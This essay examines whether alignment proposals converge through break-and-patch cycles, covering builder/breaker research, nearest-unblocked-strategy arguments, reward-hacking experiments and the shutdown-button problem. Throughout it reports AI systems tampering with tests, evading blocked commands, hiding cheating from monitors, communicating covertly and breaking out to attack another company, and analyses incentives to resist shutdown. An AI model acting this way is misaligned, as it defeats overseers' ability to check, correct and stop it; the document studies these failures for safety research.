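# Break-and-patch cycles as evidence about whether AI alignment proposals are converging

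## What a break-and-patch cycle is

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Its literature contains many schemes for doing this and almost as many explanations of how they would fail. In a break-and-patch cycle, someone proposes a scheme, a critic shows how it goes wrong, someone repairs it, and a critic finds a fault in the repair. Cryptographers and software engineers see the same pattern in their work. Alignment researchers disagree about what the pattern shows in their field.

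Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, gave a short example in a comment on Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). It begins with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high numerical reward. If programmers write the rule for that reward by hand, the rule rarely captures everything they wanted, and the program can exploit the gap. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects could score highly by emptying the bin onto the floor and collecting the same rubbish again.

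The programmers then replace the handwritten rule with people's judgements of the system's behaviour, and the system learns to earn good ones. This prevents the robot's failure, since anyone watching would rate it badly, but it doesn't prevent harm that people can't recognize. Shah imagines a system that writes a well-researched report on a divisive moral question. The judges like the report, but the system chose it after calculating that it would inflame partisanship and lead to civil war.

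The next repair gives the judges AI assistants that can point out consequences a person would miss. Christiano's version is called iterated amplification. In theory, the repair fails if the system knows something that the judges and their assistants together can't find out. For example, the system might learn a language just by reading a large amount of text in it, and then seek power whenever it works in that language, where its overseers may not be able to tell.

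A *proposal* is a stated scheme for making an AI system safe or for choosing what it should aim at. An *objection* is an argument that a proposal fails, and a *break* is an objection or demonstration that defeats the proposal as stated. A *patch* is a change made to a proposal in response to a break. *Convergence* means that successive versions of a proposal approach one with no serious flaws, including undiscovered ones. Undiscovered flaws count because critics can run out of ideas while flaws remain.

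It can be hard to tell an objection from a break, as the next step of the same cycle shows. To repair iterated amplification, Christiano considered imitative generalization, which searches for a description of the world that a human can understand and use to predict the AI's data. He then objected that the AI might model the world as atoms and read its predictions off the simulated atoms of a computer. The description would then leave out how atoms make up the things people care about, because those facts wouldn't improve the predictions. This scenario turned out to contradict itself, since a detailed simulation of physics can't include the computer that runs it. Christiano reworked it around a model that was merely lower-level than human concepts, or alien to them, and found the same problem. He then accepted it as probably a real failure and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

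### The builder and the breaker

Christiano uses the cycle as a research method, alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. An algorithm also fails if it's safe but can't compete with unsafe alternatives. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to make an AI disclose what it knows, describes the method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the system. The breaker describes a test case, which is a hypothetical world with only the details that matter, such as how the AI and its human judges reason. The builder says what the trained system ought to do in that world. The breaker then looks for a bad behaviour that the same training could just as well have produced.

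Christiano and colleagues let the breaker use any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely, and they keep going until they can't think of a counterexample despite trying hard. Christiano's reasons are mostly practical. Inventing a failure story is often quicker than working out how a real system behaves, and an algorithm that survives every story should work however AI technology turns out. But finding such an algorithm may be impossible. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and said that the optimism behind that figure came largely from intuition.

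Under this rule breaks are easy to produce, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of danger than an equally long list of failures in deployed systems. Shah asked how easy it could get. A critic could object to every proposal that the designers will overlook some circumstance, and that the system will have learned a rule that works everywhere except there. Christiano replied that this objection is only the start of a story. The critic still has to say what the rule is, what the circumstance is and why disaster follows, and some stories turn out to be implausible once those details are added. Both agreed that it takes judgement to decide when a story is detailed enough, and Shah doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgement. If critics require different amounts of detail, the number of breaks they report depends partly on their standards.

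Some breaks are also more useful than others. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) presents the game as a cooperative one in which both players want a plan that works and each guards against a different kind of error. On this view, a good counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski's example counts against any scheme that teaches an AI through feedback. Any feedback the teachers give is equally consistent with a system that has learned the intended lesson and with one that has learned how the feedback process works and aims to manipulate it.

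Early in the game, plans and objections are both informal. Demski suggests that it's a sign of progress if the breaker later has only fiddly technical complaints, because a breaker who saw a general fault would have raised it. But Demski adds in a footnote that the breaker may vaguely sense that the whole plan is doomed and be able to put only the technical faults into words.

A commenter on Demski's essay thought the method could mislead researchers who treat each speculative danger as settled, because they would keep rejecting simple approaches until they were exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In the commenter's example, developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond, a breaker objects that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead of the diamond, and the builder abandons ordinary reinforcement learning. The commenter would have preferred to ask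 which training conditions produce which outcome, and to run experiments. Demski answered that a builder may use such arguments to contest a counterexample, and that players should return to discarded options when they get stuck. That seems right about the rules, but the commenter was worried about how people apply them in practice. A field could produce breaks for years because it gave up a workable idea too early.

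### Counterexample-guided search

Another commenter, writing under Christiano's essay, pointed out that computer scientists already have algorithms of this shape. The builder wants a proposal *x* such that, for every plausible world *y*, *x* is safe in *y*. In logical notation:

∃*x* ∀*y* : Safe(*x*, *y*)

The "for every" requirement is the hard part, because nobody can check all the worlds one by one. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a technique for getting a computer to write programs, handles the same difficulty by keeping a list of inputs on which earlier programs failed. One component, the synthesizer, proposes a program that is correct on every input in the list. A second component, the verifier, searches for an input on which that program fails. If it finds one, it adds the input to the list and the synthesizer proposes another program. If no such input exists, CEGIS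 returns the program.

The University of Washington's *Theory*, a set of lecture notes on program synthesis, gives the example of finding a number *c* such that *c* · *x* = *x* + *x* for every whole number *x*. The list of counterexamples starts empty, so any candidate is allowed, and the synthesizer proposes *c* = 0. The verifier finds that this fails at *x* = 1, where the result should be 2, not 0. The next candidate must work for *x* = 1, so the synthesizer proposes *c* = 2. The verifier finds no counterexample, and the search ends after two rounds. A larger example in the same notes has 243 candidate programs, and two counterexamples are enough to identify the right one.

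CEGIS is certain to find the correct program when the number of candidates is finite, but with infinitely many it may never finish, as Jha and Seshia explain in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014). Even in the finite case it can be slow, according to *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015). But the search can sometimes finish quickly even with infinitely many candidates, because how many a counterexample eliminates depends on how the candidates relate to one another. Jha and Seshia describe a puzzle in which the target is either the set of all possible strings of symbols or that set with a single string missing, so there are infinitely many possible answers. If the first guess is "all strings", the verifier either accepts it or returns the missing string, which identifies the target.

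They also examined whether better counterexamples make more problems solvable. Always supplying the smallest available counterexample did not change which problems the method could solve. Supplying only counterexamples smaller than some earlier correct example let the method solve some new problems but prevented it from solving some it could solve before. These theorems are only indirectly relevant to Demski's advice because they concern which problems the search can ever solve, and an informative counterexample might still save a great deal of time.

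Alignment research lacks several things that make CEGIS dependable. A verifier can prove that no counterexample exists, whereas researchers' failure to think of one is much weaker evidence. A verifier's counterexamples are also real, while researchers' objections can be wrong, as Christiano's first objection to imitative generalization was. Nobody has a list of the possible proposals, and Christiano concedes that the problem statement is very imprecise because it depends on what counts as a "plausible" story. Alignment research does share the basic mechanism of CEGIS, in which each break narrows what the next proposal can be. Mathematically, this narrowing could converge on a solution or continue without reaching one.

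### Two readings of the same record

On the optimistic reading, breaks are the ordinary way in which research advances. An unsigned comment on *Patch resistance*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, says that someone working on a hard theoretical problem often sees many promising approaches, each with at least one thing that doesn't quite work. According to the comment, that gap is generally impossible to cross until the researcher understands it, and the rest is often easy after that. Christiano likewise observes that theoretical problems surprisingly often end either in a solution or in a clear account of why there isn't one. If failure stories piled up and he couldn't think of a new algorithm, he would try to unify them into an argument that alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a second way to succeed.

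On the pessimistic reading, the breaks persist because the proposals aren't approaching a solution. Arbital calls a difficulty *patch-resistant* if simple repairs move it elsewhere instead of removing it. One cause, described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, is that an optimizer that meets a prohibition tends to choose the most similar option the prohibition doesn't cover. Another is a lack of *correlated coverage*, which a domain has when getting a few cases right for the right reason gets the rest right too. Mathematics seems to have it, since a system that can prove several very different hard theorems can probably prove others without special help. Human values may lack this property. If they consist of many independent details, getting one right doesn't help with the others. Arbital also warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability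 will probably break at a much higher one.

In the article's historical example, early AI researchers tried to express in formal logic reasoning such as "a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake", since an earthquake can also set off the alarm. They kept having to add exceptions. Causal models, which represent what causes what and with what probability, later captured this reasoning compactly. The patches would never have converged, but the problem was solvable, so Arbital says that a patch-resistant problem need not be unsolvable.

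The history of iterated amplification is just as ambiguous. Christiano recalls discussing the language example in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought something like the scheme might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had concluded that it needed more fundamental ingredients. He attributes the delay partly to not yet knowing what a safe system would have to do, which he now finds obvious. An optimist can point to the clearer understanding, while a pessimist can point to how long the person best placed to judge the objection took to appreciate it.

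Something similar is true of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) sets out a different plan, which is to estimate from a model's internal workings how often it would behave catastrophically, then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Nobody at ARC used to know how to approach one part of the plan, but it has recently become a series of bounded technical questions. Another part would detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, and the author says they have no idea how to make it work.

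Which of these readings is correct matters most to those deciding whether to give a powerful AI system authority now or wait for more research. If proposals are converging, each year of waiting removes some of the flaws, and at some point the remaining risk may be worth taking. If patches only move the flaws around, another year of the same work produces a longer list of known failures but little extra safety. Money would then be better spent on new methods, or on safeguards that don't depend on having solved alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for such safeguards because developers who can't guarantee that a model is aligned can still try to catch and correct misalignment.

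New failures keep appearing. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Patches are also getting easier to produce, now that AI systems have begun to propose them. In one such project, Anthropic scores an AI's proposed fixes for a given failure on three to five tests, and holds back another that the AI never sees to check that the fix generalizes. This method works where a test exists. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and regards conceptual work as harder to evaluate. More research could therefore produce many tested repairs to known failures while doing much less for a proposal whose flaws show up only in argument.

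## Forbidding bad behaviour one item at a time

The simplest way to patch an AI that does something its designers dislike is to add a rule against that behaviour and change nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that a series of such rules wouldn't converge. Arbital presents the argument as a story about programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy.

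At first, the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish, so the programmers give it more computing power. It can now consider more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any event in which the AI administers heroin. The AI becomes slightly more capable and plans to use cocaine instead. The programmers then penalize every prohibited drug they can find, and the AI plans to research a new drug that isn't on their list.

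The programmers eventually define a category covering any psychoactive drug the AI might force on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. When the programmers forbid machines, it plans to pay humans to administer it. The programmers extend the penalty to involuntary drugging by anyone, with an exception so that the AI won't try to shut down psychiatric hospitals. The AI then plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

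After the programmers add a penalty for persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer change its goals against its will. Then it notices an option that no rule mentions, which is to alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of opiates and look after the twitching bodies.

The programmers in the story have considerable advantages: they can read the AI's plans and, for most of the story, edit its goals. Yudkowsky concedes that the story might end safely if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and let them correct it. But he wouldn't want anyone to rely on that while running a system whose goal is to maximize happiness by any method not yet forbidden.

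### Why each patch seems to work

The general form needs only a little notation. Let *U*ᵢ be the score the AI gives each option at stage *i*, and let *X*ᵢ be the option with the highest score among those it can consider. The programmers dislike *X*ᵢ, so they add a penalty *P*ᵢ:

*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ

Here *P*ᵢ is −100 for options in the forbidden category and 0 for all others, so the patch doesn't change how the other options rank against each other. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and tidying files 20, and the AI hasn't thought of cocaine yet. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, the AI tidies files, and the programmers conclude that the patch worked. Once the AI can consider cocaine, cocaine becomes the new optimum *X*ᵢ₊₁, just outside the boundary of *P*ᵢ, and this would happen even if the penalty were 1,000.

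This is the nearest unblocked strategy in its original setting. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that the best option the AI can currently think of is harmless. The story's last failure is the worst because the programmers learn that a rule is incomplete when the AI's options expand, and by then the AI may be able to resist another patch.

### Where patching comes to an end

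Arbital lists three preconditions for this pattern: the AI is doing some kind of search, the domain is rich, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Patching can succeed if any of them is missing.

A system that only copied what people do would have no goal that led it to switch to cocaine when heroin was forbidden. Language models begin by learning to predict text, which is close to copying, but developers then train many of them by reinforcement learning, which is a search for outputs that score well. The degree to which current models have such a goal therefore depends on their training.

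A domain is rich if its designers can't be sure they have described every option close to the forbidden one. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because the board has only nine squares and no other square is strategically almost the same as the centre. A programmer can keep a program from playing in the centre with one rule. Games with longer rulebooks can be rich enough to cause trouble. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and the tournament's directors changed the rules to stop one of its tactics. Lenat reported that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One of them involved a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

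Chess is complex, but success in it can be specified exactly. A program that can recognise checkmate doesn't need an endless list of moves to avoid. Yudkowsky adds that a weak early program might inexplicably throw away its queen on the right edge of the board, and that a rule against this could well lead it to do the same on the left edge. Some real tasks also have exact specifications. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test environment around an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A computer can check the answer perfectly, so a developer who rewarded only correct answers would have no cheating to patch. The researchers deliberately rewarded passing a test that the model could edit, which is a less exact measure of success.

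Most of what people want from an AI has no definition nearly as precise as that of checkmate. The argument is strongest for these goals and much weaker for narrow tasks with checkable results.

### Two reasons why patches might keep failing

Arbital attributes most alleged cases of patch resistance to one of two sources. One is that some behaviour is useful for almost any goal. An AI can usually achieve more if nobody turns it off, for example, so if designers block one way of avoiding shutdown, it still has a reason to find another. That reason comes from the goal itself and doesn't depend on any detail the designers left out.

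The other source is the complexity of human values. In Arbital's example, designers who want an AI to do good notice that people who are doing well tend to smile, so they build an AI that tries to increase smiling. The AI proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. The designers redefine the goal as the brain states that normally produce smiles, and the AI proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic change that makes the brain produce its own drugs. They explain that happiness should come from events that naturally cause it, and the AI proposes to put everyone in a simulated world.

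The problem here is how much the designers left unsaid. Yudkowsky compares the instruction "do X, but not in a weird, worthless way" to the word "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers a very complicated region of possible molecules. If "worthless" is equally complicated, a few examples won't convey it. And if values lack correlated coverage, each correction fixes only the detail it concerns.

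These explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is an incentive, designers need to remove it. If the system instead lacks a concept, learning it could end the need for patches, even though nobody could write the concept down. Yudkowsky suggests replacing the list of forbidden behaviours with a list of approved kinds of strategy, and limiting the AI to those.

### Replies from Christiano and Armstrong

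In comments under the article on nearest unblocked strategies, Christiano agreed with most of the argument but drew a different conclusion. He read it as a reason to reject the family of designs that pursue an explicit, directly written goal. Such designs fail for many reasons, and he doubted anyone would ever build a system to "maximize X" with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". Researchers who dismiss the problem may expect advanced AI to work differently.

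Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano seemed to disagree about whether advanced systems will search a rich space of options for the best one. Christiano had hopes for approval-directed agents, which do what a human overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky bet that they would search this way too once someone filled in the details. He also promised to state in the article that the problem depends on this kind of search and on values that nobody can write down precisely.

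Part of Christiano's prediction has come true, since nobody programs a leading language model with a written formula for happiness. But during training, developers do lower the reward for behaviour they dislike. That is still a goal with penalties attached, although the model's eventual motives depend on what it learns from those penalties.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that an AI treat the rules it is given as examples and work out what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners add the rule "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and gets a new rule each time. Armstrong would have the robot infer the general rule, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalization, because the robot has to recognize white vases in every room and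 every kind of light. He also hoped that an AI with enough varied patches could infer restrictions very different from any it had been given, such as "don't imprison small children".

A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones, so some learners can generalise from a single prohibition. But the patches fit more than one lesson, a difficulty Demski raised about feedback. A robot that had learned only to avoid whatever makes its owners add rules could break a vase and hide the pieces. Armstrong also saw this danger. Which lesson a system learns depends on how it is trained, and researchers have begun to test this.

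### Penalties during training

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests that check its program so that it scores well without doing the task.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment that closely resembles Yudkowsky's story. They built 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations with known loopholes, leaving out the amendments that had closed those loopholes. A language model wrote plans for doing well under the rules, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. After each round, the researchers prohibited every successful exploit, then continued training. Plans that broke a prohibition received no reward.

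The model was not told to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered the ones behind 61% of the historical amendments. For US drug patents, its discoveries followed the order of events: first a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, then others that bills still before Congress would address. When the researchers extended the training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the simulations, the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. It often kept the same trick and adapted it to the wording of the latest rule. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

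The researchers also varied the size of the penalties, from zero to 20 times the original. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many historical loopholes the model eventually found, much as the formula above would predict. The search mattered more, since a model given the same growing list of prohibitions but not updated through training found only 43% of the loopholes.

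The best scores came early in most of the longer runs, so the later loopholes were usually worth less. An optimist could argue that the patches may have closed the highest-scoring loopholes, even though they never closed them all. The process was also a simulation in which AI models wrote the patches and judged the matches, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out a defence that works.

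In other experiments, models replaced a blocked cheat with a different one. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the tests. Both tried to cheat from the first step, but they wrote replacement tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about 10 training steps, they tried to solve the problems honestly. They rarely succeeded on medium and hard problems, and after about 25 steps they returned to cheating with a simpler method that worked. This happened in all five repetitions for each model.

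Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest work earned so little reward. On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other still returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, both models returned to cheating sooner. So a ban may hold better when the system has a good alternative. The happiness story doesn't include one, because tidying files would never score as well as heroin.

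Khalifa and colleagues showed that a few examples of cheating in the training data can be enough to start a model cheating. They first trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Several models that previously hadn't cheated then learned to do so under reinforcement learning, and one reached a rate of 96%. That model disabled the test, while a smaller one changed the problem to one it could solve, so protecting the test file would have stopped only the first. Models that learned to cheat in the arithmetic game also cheated on other programming tasks, so repairing the game afterwards wouldn't have been enough.

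Wu and Tang tried a penalty that covered more than one particular cheat. They collected pairs of sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished the two. None of the sentences were about programming, but the same pattern separated cheating programs from honest ones with a score of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They then reduced the reward for outputs that showed the pattern strongly, which suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the pattern only while the model was writing. This is close to what Armstrong had in mind, because the models already had a general concept of a shortcut that nobody needed to spell out. However, the models were small and had one obvious way to cheat.

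### Repairs to the environment

Developers can also leave the reward alone and remove opportunities to cheat. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for such opportunities in three collections of programming problems. One attempt per task to pass without a correct solution succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the first collection, 9 of 112 in the second and 2 of 62 in the third. More attempts might have found more faults, but the variation between collections suggests that careful design makes a large difference.

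The developers of the language model MiMo went further. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how they set a separate AI agent to look for exploits in their training environments. The agent found many that they hadn't seen during training and that their earlier clean-up had missed. They fixed these and repeated the process until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment. This cycle ended, as in tic-tac-toe, but only for this agent, and a more capable one might find more exploits.

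A list of forbidden commands is a weaker kind of repair. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes AI agents working on mathematical problems. A program checked their proofs and blocked four commands. One agent found a feature of the same language that was not blocked and that let it make an unproven statement trivially true. The system saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, and the agents had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

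*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects similar cases from leading developers. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. At OpenAI, models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system to pass messages to one another, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed in July 2026, when the system crashed. The company revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued the training. Within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests.

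That sequence is much closer to the happiness story than MiMo's is. The models were working in a large, real computer system whose weaknesses nobody had listed, and the patches covered the weaknesses the models had already used.

### Instructions and permission

Changing the instructions takes less work than rebuilding an environment, but the results vary. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original instructions. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. With a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%, and with "Please do not reward hack" it was 70%.

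Developers now report similar figures on tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a cheating rate of 45% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 under default instructions, and false claims to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), compares two earlier Claude models with and without an instruction not to cheat.

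| Model and type of impossible task | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction made a large difference to the newer model in both settings. In the older model, it coincided with more cheating on computer tasks, so the effect of a prohibition evidently depends on the model as well as the wording.

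Rogero reports that Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat on tasks in training, known as reward hacking, also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models to do those things. Training with human feedback removed the behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, as one would expect of a patch tied to particular situations.

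A technique called inoculation prompting did better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following its instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for defying them. This patch is unusual because it changes what the model learns from the bad behaviour instead of forbidding it, so developers don't have to list the ways to cheat.

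Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to give models the same permission in the form of background knowledge. The researchers trained them on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The effect of such documents is also hard to predict. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that texts which merely discuss reward hacking can make it either more or less common. Dubiński and colleagues found in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden, so that it appears only in certain contexts. A developer who tested the model only in other contexts would think the repair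 had worked.

### Cheating among agents

Most of these experiments study one model at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see one another's work. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only way to pass the test was to cheat in a way the instructions forbade.

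Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Vaid then tried several ways of withdrawing that approval. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated too. The label marked the cheat as unacceptable, but agents could still see in the record working code that passed.

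The agents repeated a forbidden act instead of looking for a permitted one, so this isn't quite a nearest unblocked strategy. But it shows that catching a cheat may not stop it when other agents can see how it worked. The habit carried over to new problems more in some settings than in others. In the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

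Other interventions were more effective. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered one model's cheating rate from 86% to 44%. Like Wu and Tang's easier problems, the note may have made honest failure less of a disadvantage.

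Claude Opus 5.5 needed none of this. It followed the rule in every case, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. The result is the kind Armstrong hoped for, at least on this task, because the model did what its designers would have wanted instead of the forbidden behaviour.

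### What a penalized model learns

Some developers have reduced cheating across a range of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a December 2026 comparison by the AI safety firm Gray Swan across 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Rates this low across varied scenarios would be surprising if every fix only moved the cheating to a similar strategy.

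They don't reveal which lesson the models learned, however. A model that dislikes cheating and a model that expects a penalty for it would both do well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to tell them apart. They train two copies of a model on different artificial documents. One copy learns that the grader, the system that scores its work, rewards a certain feature while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. They then measure how often each copy's work contains the feature and subtract the second rate from the first. A model that always followed the grader would show a gap of 100 percentage points, and a model that ignored both preferences would show a gap of zero.

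They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, using harmless choices of programming style. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. In a separate test, whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty affected a late version's honesty far more than an early version's. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may therefore change only what a model believes about rewards. Penalizing whatever a monitor detects can also teach a model to conceal its cheating.

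Christiano gave a similar warning in 2026, when he returned to lead ARC. He wrote that training models in environments that penalize bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward and just try harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely. If such a model were capable enough, it might eventually escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalized. Christiano isn't sure that current training would produce such models, and he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

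In the terms of Yudkowsky's story, such a model has generalized from its patches to the wrong category: it avoids only what people can notice and punish. Developers would see the low cheating rates of late 2026 whether their models had learned this or the intended lesson. Højmark and colleagues' measure could help distinguish the two, but they tried it on o3 and two open models, not on the models that now cheat least.

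## The shutdown button

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, and forbidding specific ways to resist doesn't remove that reason. Since 2010, researchers have tried to design an agent that never has this reason. They usually study a small version of the problem, in which programmers want an agent to stop when they press a button.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the requirements that most later work has used. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would normally resist. For the button, they want a utility function, which is the score the agent gives each possible outcome, such that the agent:

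1. shuts down when somebody presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The list has hardly changed since, so we can see what each new proposal gained or lost. Soares and colleagues ruled out penalties for deception at the start, because the agent would look for the nearest unblocked strategy. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

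### Two goals and a switch

The obvious design gives the agent two goals. Let *N* be its score under the normal goal, which counts if nobody presses the button, and *S* its score under a shutdown goal, which counts if somebody does.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips. Its best plan scores 10 if the programmers don't press the shutdown button, and shutting down safely scores 2 if they do. They will press it with a probability of 50%, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the agent can jam the button by making one fewer paperclip, jamming it is worth 9, so it does. The programmers might respond by raising the score for shutdown to 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 15, but making sure they press it is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general, and they consider the second potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach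 the button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

The design works only if the two scores are equal, and the programmers can't arrange that in advance because they don't know what the agent's best plan will be.

### Utility indifference

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent work out the difference for itself. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, this was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. Armstrong added a compensating term θ to the shutdown score, set so that the best available plan is worth the same either way:

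max over *a* of (E[*S* | *a*] + θ) = max over *a* of E[*N* | *a*]

Here *a* is an action or plan, and E[*S* | *a*] is the shutdown score the agent expects if it chooses *a*. In the example θ is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is now worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as no press. Jamming the button still scores 9, so the agent does not jam it.

Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found the flaw. Suppose the agent is about to build machines. If they stop when somebody presses the button, *N* stays at 10 and *S* at 2. Machines that ignore the button are slightly easier to build, so *N* rises to 10.1, but they carry on dangerously after a press, and *S* falls to −1,000. The agent recalculates θ as 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, which makes a press worth −1,000 + 1,010.1 = 10.1. Because the compensation cancels the whole loss, the agent builds the dangerous machines to save a tenth of a paperclip. For the same reason, it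 would delete its own shutdown code if that saved any effort.

The programmers could fix θ permanently at 8. But if the agent's prospects then improved, perhaps because it won a lottery, 8 would be too little and the agent would want to jam the button again. If the agent planned to update θ later, its present self wouldn't approve of its future self's goals. Arbital concludes that designers should never put a minus sign in front of a utility function, as θ does with *S*.

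Soares and colleagues analysed a version that recalculates θ for each action. They proved that the agent will never give up any part of its normal score to change the chance of a press, which covers most of the second and third requirements. The same theorem implies that it will never give up any of that score to make its successors obey the button, so the agent fails the fourth requirement completely.

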